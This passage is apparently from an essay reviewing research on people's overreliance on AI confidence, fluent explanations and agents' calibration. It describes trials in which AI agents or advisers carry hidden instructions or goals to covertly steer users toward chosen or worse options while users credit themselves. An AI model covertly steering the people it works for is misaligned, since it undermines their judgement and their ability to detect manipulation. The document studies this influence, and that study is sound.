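In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with 45 bilingual people for each of three languages paired with English. Participants relied on answers with strengtheners 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is far below the 89% in the earlier experiment, so reliance depends a good deal on who takes part and which phrases they see.

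The bilingual participants relied on answers with every kind of certainty marker, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and GPT-4o did too. When the researchers prompted it to mark its certainty, 59% of its markers in Japanese were hedges. Hedging that common gives people little reason to doubt any particular answer, so it may not make them more careful.

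Rathi and colleagues also calculate an "overreliance risk" by multiplying the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of such answers that people relied on. For GPT-4o this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, and for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B it gives 25% and 55%. Nobody observed these combined rates directly, because the errors come from exam questions and the reliance from geography trivia. The calculation also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is plausible only where they cannot judge the answer for themselves.

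### What the model knows and what its reader thinks it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can read as a measure of its internal confidence. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with participants' estimates of the chance that a model's answer was right. Participants read the answer with its usual explanation, and most lacked the expertise to answer the question themselves.

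The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers' estimates did. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher internal confidence 75% to 78% of the time, but readers rated it as more likely to be right only 59% to 60% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the answers were right.

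The models in that experiment (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but their internal confidence was typical in quality. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of internal confidence for various models and methods and finds that most fall between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, readers' estimates were higher when the phrase expressed more confidence. Longer explanations also raised the estimates but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that readers judged those answers more accurately. However, this was a reanalysis, and no participant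 used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answers, which were no more accurate in the matched cases. They adopted the model's choice 82% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one. When participants departed from the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

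### When people have an answer of their own

A developer usually has some idea of what her code should do, so she can weigh the agent's confidence against her own. Fregosi and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw advice from what they took to be an AI system, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer.

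The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten, which still made it more accurate than people working alone, who had solved about 26% in a pilot study. On eight puzzles, the confidence matched the advice's accuracy, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it was moderate. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the confidence matched and by 2 points where it was reversed.

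These averages combine two kinds of mistake, and an odds ratio measures each one. The first compares how often people who got wrong advice abandoned a right answer with how often they kept it. The second compares how often people who got right advice stuck with a wrong answer with how often they corrected it. A ratio of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

| Confidence shown with the advice | Wrong advice: right answer abandoned rather than kept | Right advice: person stayed wrong rather than corrected |
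|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made wrong advice more persuasive, as the heuristic predicts, but people who started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up. Low confidence affected right advice more than wrong advice. When confidence dropped from high to low, the ratio for rejecting right advice rose about elevenfold, while the ratio for accepting wrong advice fell to about a third. An assistant that hedges when it is right can therefore lead users to reject right advice much more often.

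The wrong-advice ratio leaves out people who started with one wrong answer and moved to another. The design also has a serious weakness, because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice and confidence. The puzzles with confident wrong advice may just have had tempting wrong answers, and no analysis can rule that out with so few puzzles.

Participants rejected more correct advice when its confidence did not match its correctness. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatch. The study's design allows a simpler explanation, because all the correct advice in those cases came with low confidence, and people tended to reject low-confidence advice anyway.

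### When people can check

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them consult any source, including the web. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers with linked sources from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was personal ("I'm not sure, but") in one group and impersonal ("It's not clear, but") in the other. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

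The hedges still helped on questions that the system got wrong. People answered these questions correctly 65% of the time without AI and 33% of the time when they saw only unhedged answers. In the group that saw personal hedges, accuracy on these questions was 44% when the answer had no hedge and 52% when it had one. On questions that the system got right, the hedge lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Because the hedges were uninformative, the gain must have come from people taking more care. This breakdown was exploratory, and the impersonal hedges had weaker effects on overall accuracy and agreement.

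People showed some of that care by checking hedged answers more often. In the group with personal hedges, they reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. The difference between people with and without AI was much larger. Those without AI searched for 93% of the questions, while those who saw only unhedged answers searched for 19%. People with AI could read the system's links instead of searching, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But having an answer at all seems to have reduced searching far more than its wording did, which fits the finding that people check less even when an aid has a neutral style.

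The clearest contrary evidence, which concerns an honest signal, comes from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In the study, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles on 200 missions. An automated recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to compare travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery for themselves, and after each mission they learned whether the recommender had been right.

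About half of the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students knew that its highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and its somewhat confident advice 60%. The information made no overall difference. Students who had it accepted 89% of the right recommendations and rejected 72% of the wrong ones, compared with 88% and 73% for students without it.

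Yet the students did respond to the labels. They accepted 36% of wrong recommendations labeled "highly confident" and 26% of those labeled "somewhat confident". They also accepted slightly more of the right recommendations when the label was "highly confident", 91% compared with 87%, and decided faster. The labels changed how willing they were to agree but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

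Heeding an honest "highly confident" label does little harm because few errors carry it, though it becomes dangerous when many do. In every 100 missions, 25 recommendations were wrong, and only 5 of those had the label. Students accepted 36% of these 5 and 26% of the other 20, or about 2 errors and 5 errors respectively, so most of the errors they accepted were ones the recommender had been less sure about.

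Earlier experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review had mixed results. Pilots who saw how confident a system was in its advice about ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias. But many reported that they disagreed with the advice whenever confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. In a task where people used an aid to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, showing people how certain the aid was brought no benefit, whether as a rating, odds or a percentage.

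The null result is evidence against displaying confidence as a remedy, but much weaker evidence that people ignore the confidence they are shown. It does suggest that they heed it less when they have other evidence. Hedges cut reliance by about 80 percentage points when people had only the wording to go on, and reduced agreement with the system by 6 to 14 points when people could search the web. Lower displayed confidence reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points when people had the vehicles' data in front of them. The comparison is rough because "somewhat confident" is a much milder signal than "I'm not sure" and the tasks differ in most other ways.

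### Accepting an answer and interrupting an agent

These experiments mostly measure whether people accept a single answer. None randomises the tone of a working agent and times how long its user takes to interrupt. The nearest measures are response times. In the medical experiment, people spent 2.2 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.8 minutes on those without one. In the vehicle experiment, students took 12.0 seconds to make correct decisions when confidence was lower and 10.3 seconds when it was higher. Both results are consistent with doubt making people check more carefully, but the people in both experiments were already paying attention.

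Tone could matter more when people supervise an agent. In each experiment, participants were asked for a decision and given at least some time to make it. An agent, by contrast, continues by default, so a user who does nothing has accepted the step. A confident message could then cause harm by keeping her from opening the code, in which case she would never weigh the message's claim against what she can see.

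Tone could also matter less because an agent's user sees dozens of messages in a session and may stop reading them closely, or judge the agent by its results instead. A developer who is in a meeting doesn't read the messages, so their wording can't affect her until she comes back. The experiments support the claim that people take confidence as evidence, but they don't show how many steps would pass before someone caught a confidently worded error.

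### Learning what an assistant's confidence is worth

People who use the same assistant every day could learn to adjust for how confident it sounds, and *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence, from 0% to 100%. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

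The AI was right half of the time in every group. In one group, answers above 50% confidence were mostly right and answers below it were mostly wrong. The threshold was 75% for an overconfident AI and 25% for an underconfident one. In the last group, answers given with low confidence were probably right.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
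|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The heuristic is visible in the first ten trials, when people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers and people with the reversed AI did worse than chance. Consistent overconfidence did no lasting harm once people had seen enough of the AI's results. By the end, people with the overconfident AI accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and judged it as well as the other groups judged theirs.

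Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. Let *c* be the confidence the AI reports and *v* the chance of being right that a person reads into it. Then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its confidence. After each trial she compares *v* with what happened and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the error. With the average values for the overconfident condition, she would take a report of 60% confidence to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right at the start, and about a 32% chance at the end. By then her general trust had fallen and her sensitivity to confidence had risen.

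People found reversed confidence much harder to adjust to. In that condition, 44% of them still got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The model suggests that these people ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, with *w* close to zero, while the successful ones learned to trust the AI less when it was more confident. People seem able to discount an assistant's consistent overconfidence, but many don't learn to treat confidence as a warning.

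People may find it harder to correct for a temporary spell of overconfidence than for constant overconfidence. In a second part of their trivia experiment, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave people 50 rounds with feedback. When the wording was always confident for right answers and hedged for wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, after which the wording always fitted the answers. This group relied on 73% of the confident errors, and even when the wording fitted, they made the right choice only 86% of the time. A group that saw five hedged right answers instead recovered to 98%.

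People can learn from feedback how often confident wording accompanies errors, which they need to know to apply the decision rule for checking. Li and Steyvers made this unusually easy to learn. Their AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner would have judged 97% of trials correctly. On the measure of discrimination used above, its confidence would score over 99%, compared with 70% to 85% for real models on factual questions. A weaker signal should take longer to learn. The researchers also expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

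Silent errors make feedback misleading. In the billing example, 935 of every 1,000 steps come with a confident message, and 80 of those 935 are faulty. Suppose 60 of the 80 errors are silent and the developer never hears of them. She learns of only 20 errors in 935 confident steps, so she estimates the risk at 2.1% when it is 8.6%. Checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. Even if she learns carefully from everything she sees, she could become a little surer each week that she can stay in her meeting when the message is confident.

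## Fluent prose and good reasons as a separate influence

The experiments on confidence varied how sure an assistant sounded. People may also accept a message because it is easy to read or because it gives reasons. An agent's messages usually combine all three qualities, but they can occur separately. "Refunds handled" sounds sure but gives no reasons. A page of test output may contain excellent reasons for accepting a function but be hard to read. An agent can also begin a clear, well-argued explanation by saying that it may be wrong.

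### When an honest hedge doesn't lead to a check

Suppose that at the end of step 7 the billing agent writes that it thinks the totals are right but hasn't tested every case. It then explains in three clear paragraphs how the function groups charges by member, why it rounds only at the end, and how it treats people who join mid-month. Everything in the explanation is true and the developer follows it easily, but she doesn't notice that it leaves out refunds.

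In the earlier example, hesitant messages accompanied 45 sound steps and 20 faulty ones, a 31% chance of error, so she should check the code. But after reading the explanation, she feels as if she has already checked. If she believes that reading it would have revealed 90% of errors, she expects to have missed only 2 of the 20 faulty steps. Among the remaining 47 steps, 2 would then be faulty, or 4.3%, which is below her 5% threshold for checking, so she moves on. If such explanations really reveal only 10% of errors, she misses 18 faulty steps, and the risk is 18 in 63, or 29%.

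This developer gave the agent's hedge its proper weight but overestimated how good a check her reading was. In the decision rule, misleading confidence distorts *p*, the chance of an error, while an easy explanation can also distort *d*, the chance that a check finds one. Better hedging would not correct the distortion of *d*.

### Why easy reading can pass for knowledge

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which people take something in, and psychologists have found that people use this feeling of ease as a cue to other things, including truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder-to-read ones at about the chance rate.

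Fluent delivery also affects how much people think they have learned. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues showed students one of two short videos of a lecturer explaining a scientific concept. In one she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the polished version expected to remember more and rated the lecturer as more effective, but they did not score significantly higher on the test.

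A second experiment in the same paper fits the argument about checking less well. Students could study a written version of the lecture afterwards, and those who had seen the polished video had a higher opinion of the lecturer but did not spend significantly less time studying the text.

Making text harder to read doesn't seem to make people think harder. A well-known experiment suggested that people solve tricky arithmetic problems better when they appear in a faint, awkward font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. The evidence that ease of reading changes people's judgements is therefore better than the evidence that it changes how carefully they work, and there is little reason to expect people to supervise an agent better when its prose is clumsy.

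*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on judgement and AI, argues that people often stop searching once a language model gives them a fluent, coherent answer. It adds that a notice saying the system "may make mistakes" can leave people's behaviour unchanged while keeping them formally responsible. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment that varied fluency alone. Steyvers and colleagues came closer when they found that longer explanations raised readers' estimates of accuracy without helping them spot errors. But a longer explanation may look better reasoned as well as more polished, so this result doesn't isolate fluency either.

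### The same recommendation with and without reasons

Researchers can isolate part of the effect by giving everyone the same recommendation and adding an explanation for only some of them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues did this in a field experiment first reported in the working paper *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024). They recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to judge 48 entries to a health innovation challenge run by MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

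Okoone, a consultancy that summarised the experiment in 2026, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations. Evaluators working alone reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time, so its influence accounted for about 21 percentage points of the agreement. The bare recommendation brought evaluators' verdicts closer to those of a panel of four experts, but the version with a rationale did not.

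The damage came mainly from recommendations to reject, which evaluators followed more readily when they included a rationale. Evaluators let through fewer entries that the panel would have rejected, but they also turned down substantially more that the panel wanted to advance. Total agreement was about the same with and without rationales, so the rationales seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. A written case against an uncertain idea may make people feel safer rejecting it.

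The working paper also distinguishes objective criteria from subjective ones, which depend on personal judgement and cannot be settled by looking something up. Evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one on the subjective criteria, but the difference was not significant on the objective criteria.

The panel's verdict is an opinion, and nobody knows which of the rejected entries would have succeeded. The experiment also cannot show whether the reasons or the fluent prose caused the effect, because every rationale had both. Another group that saw the same points as rough notes would have helped to separate the two.

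### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Those evaluators knew which verdict was the AI's and could compare it with their own. In a long task, an agent's preferences tend to enter through smaller choices along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The accompanying paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tests that assumption in a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, worked for about an hour with Claude Code.

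The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether the board should extend the service to everyone or discontinue it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices that this left open:

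| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Change over time in enrolled farms against others | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option while staying honest, leave the data unchanged, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. No analyst guessed that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

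Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If 86% follow the agent whichever option it favours, 86% choose yield per hectare when the agent favours that measure and 14% do when the agent favours the other. The difference of 72 percentage points is the trial's main estimate of the agent's influence.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning | *p*-value |
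|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The second row covers analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. This result probably rests on few decisions, because the agent stated its preference first in 77% of cases. An analyst could have taken a side before hearing that preference in at most about 46 of the 200 decisions.

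The last two effects are not statistically significant, but the agent could also shape the recommendation indirectly, because each analytical choice moved the estimated gain by several points. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly set leanings alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

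Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People are also bad at recognising such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

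### Persuasion or the easiest path

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even if they followed the agent in all of those, they must have followed it in about three-quarters of the rest to reach the overall rate of 86%. So passivity can explain much of the result, but not all of it. The switching result also suggests that the agent's arguments persuaded some analysts to change their minds.

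The trial does not show how much of the 72 points was due to fluent prose. Every analyst worked with the same articulate agent, which stated its preference, gave reasons for it and wrote the code. No group had an agent that named its preferred option without arguing for it, or one that argued clumsily. Part of the 72 points may also have come from analysts accepting the agent's option because that was less work than insisting on another.

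The study has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which matters little for an effect as large as 72 points but more for the borderline results. They tested only one task, using synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as fairly value-neutral and low-stakes, and suspects that people are harder to sway on matters they care about.

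The agent's instructions to take sides may also have made it argue harder than it normally would. But it still showed preferences when run without them, picking the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Influence when neither option is wrong

The trial shows that the agent influenced these analysts, but they did not overrely on it in the sense used so far, because none of the options they accepted was wrong. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are both reasonable measures of productivity.

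The same kind of influence does produce errors when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an option the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold, and most people still called them helpful.

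Expertise may protect people better in tasks that have wrong answers. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. Among the 50 analysts, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Knowing statistics helps people reject an invalid method, but it doesn't give them the same grounds for rejecting a valid one.

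The decision rule for checking does not cover such choices, since there is no error to find. The cooperative's board still loses something, because it asked for an analyst's judgement on a question the data could not settle and in most cases got the result of a coin flip. Because the threshold is 3% to 4% and each choice moves the estimate by several points, the coin flip could determine whether farmers keep the service.

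Turner observes that an analysis can look reasonable while depending heavily on judgement calls that its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks for mistakes will not notice this, because the code runs and the method is sound. Asking the author is unlikely to help much either, since so few authors mention the agent. For a judgement call, a supervisor needs to know what the alternatives were, who considered them and whether a different choice would change the conclusion. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses. An agent could run all of them, and the board could see how many meet its threshold.

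Consulting several experts, another common safeguard, is also less effective if they all use the same agent. Suppose 100 analysts face one of these decisions, their agents favour the same option in 91 cases, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time. About 80 of them will choose that option. This would look like broad agreement among experts, but most of it would come from one model's preferences. The calculation assumes that people follow an agent's ordinary preferences as readily as the ones set in the trial, which nobody has yet tested.

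### Should good reasons persuade?

The analysts arguably behaved sensibly in accepting an honest argument for a defensible option, as people do with a competent colleague. The agent also seems to have helped them. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and median times of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), only 11 people worked without AI, all by choice. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start. Still, the difference is large, and someone whose agent rarely makes serious mistakes has good reason to listen to it.

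The reply is strongest when applied to the content of the arguments. An analyst who learns why yield per hectare suits a farming cooperative knows something useful, whoever told her. The reply is weaker when applied to the agent's choice to argue for that measure. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have made an honest case for yield per unit of cost, so its choice wasn't evidence that one measure was better than the other. The analysts could not have known about the coin, but they could have noticed that they had heard only one side, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it.

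People may also take an agent's reasons as a report of how it reached its view. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how sensible it looks to a reader) from its faithfulness (how well it matches the process behind the model's output). The trial deliberately separated the two by having the agent give respectable statistical reasons for a preference that came from a hidden instruction. An argument can be good even if it didn't cause the agent's choice, but a reader who assumes that the agent compared both options and found one better is relying on a comparison that may never have taken place.

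Switching sides in response to a new argument is not irrational either, particularly when the options are about equally good. But analysts whose agent agreed with them almost never switched, and they had not heard the equally respectable case against their choice. Their final choices depended on which case the coin had selected. If each analyst had heard the best argument for both options, the coin would have mattered much less, and those who changed their minds would have had better reasons. The researchers suggest that agents present both cases, or ask for the user's view before giving their own.

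## Whether an agent's confidence tracks its success

Users can't easily learn how reliable an agent's confidence is if they never hear about its silent errors. Researchers can measure this reliability by comparing the agent's confidence with its results on tasks that can be checked. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it states 70% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident on its successes than on its failures, even if its average confidence is too high. An agent can have either property without the other.

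### Why good calibration may not help a supervisor

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, and both succeed on the same seven.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agent A's confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B's confidence | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% |

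Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which runs to inspect. If she has time for three, she can only pick at random, and on average she would find 0.9 of the three failures. Agent B is overconfident by 22 points, with an average confidence of 92%, but she would find every failure by inspecting its three least confident runs. She would only have to learn that 85% is a bad sign from this agent, and Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount constant overconfidence. Agent A's figures are more useful for deciding whether to delegate such work at all.

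The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort tasks into bins by stated confidence, for example 80% to 90%. For each bin, they take the gap between average confidence and the success rate, ignoring its sign. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this measure in the form

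ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · |*y_b* − *c_b*|,

where the sum runs over the bins, *n_b* is the number of tasks in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, *y_b* is the bin's success rate and *c_b* is its average confidence. Agent A scores 0, which is perfect. Agent B scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across random pairs of one success and one failure, it is how often the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The results from Steyvers and colleagues use the same comparison. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Agent B scores a perfect 1.

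Subtracting 20 points from all of an agent's estimates can greatly improve its ECE but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the estimates stays the same. A method can therefore correct overconfidence without helping anyone decide which run to inspect.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. For each task, one agent wrote the code and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read files but not run tests. It gave estimates before the work, at three points during it and after it. In another version of the final review, the agent was told to look for bugs before estimating.

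| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

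All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished good code from bad. In ordinary reviews, the models gave 72% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, well above the 45% limit in the billing example. These agents also failed far more often than one time in ten, so a user would have even less reason to be reassured.

This supports only indirectly the premise that agents show confidence on failures nearly as often as on successes, because the researchers asked for numerical estimates, while a user mostly sees the prose an agent writes as it works. The sample is also small, with only 22 successes for Gemini, so the AUROC differences in the table could be due to chance.

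Seeing the finished code may have made the estimates worse. For a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. Once there was code to read, the estimate rose to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. Like the developer reading a clear explanation of her billing function, the reviewing agent read something plausible and missed what was wrong.

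Claude's confidence usually fell as it worked, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Its average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger on successful attempts. Someone who stepped in whenever Claude's confidence dropped would have interrupted successful and failed attempts about equally often.

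Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models. It lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a failed one-line change requested an extra piece of data about books. In an ordinary review, the agent gave the change an 85% chance of success. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later function would drop that data from the output, and gave the change only a 25% chance.

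For GPT, however, the search for bugs lowered estimates almost equally on successes (about 11 points) and failures (about 12), so it improved calibration but not discrimination. A simple statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates improved calibration far more, with an expected calibration error of 0.01. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, as they should, but those differences were not statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

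A general instruction to verify seems to help less than a request to find bugs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 agent runs on scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agents overestimated their scores on average, and telling them to verify their answers did not substantially reduce the error in their estimates. In about three-quarters of the runs examined for how agents verified their work, the agent checked only the format of its answer. Detailed task instructions reduced the error, as did a tool that scored answers against the correct solution. Most users don't have such a tool, but they can write more detailed instructions.

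### Halfway through a long search

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tracked agents' confidence through much longer tasks. The agents, which used five models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web to answer difficult questions from three benchmarks and gave a confidence score with every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but 31% of the runs eventually succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34.

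The 77% is not a clean measure of overconfidence, because the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, and an agent can reasonably expect a useful search on the way to a wrong answer. More importantly, the signals tested did a poor job of separating successful runs from failed ones until the end. Halfway through, none of them, including several based on the model's word probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. The AUROC for stated confidence was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at completion. The researchers found the same late rise when they repeated the test on one model with two prompts that asked about the final answer.

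They attribute the delay to agents changing direction. For one question, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It began by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to the Nobel clue, then combined the two and found the right man. The early scores were for searches it soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and confidence predicted success much better after the last switch.

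Coding agents' confidence may be a better signal of success in the middle of a run, since these agents can't abandon changes to files as easily as a web search. On Terminal-Bench, three of the models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and changed direction less often. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64 at the same point. The tasks, models and methods of asking differed, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

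Some of this discrimination may also come from recognising hard tasks rather than noticing that a run has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Training made a small agent's stated confidence more predictive. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had more trouble telling a successful attempt at a task from a failed one. Knowing that a task is hard helps a supervisor choose which run to watch, but not decide when to step in.

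### A signal that comes late

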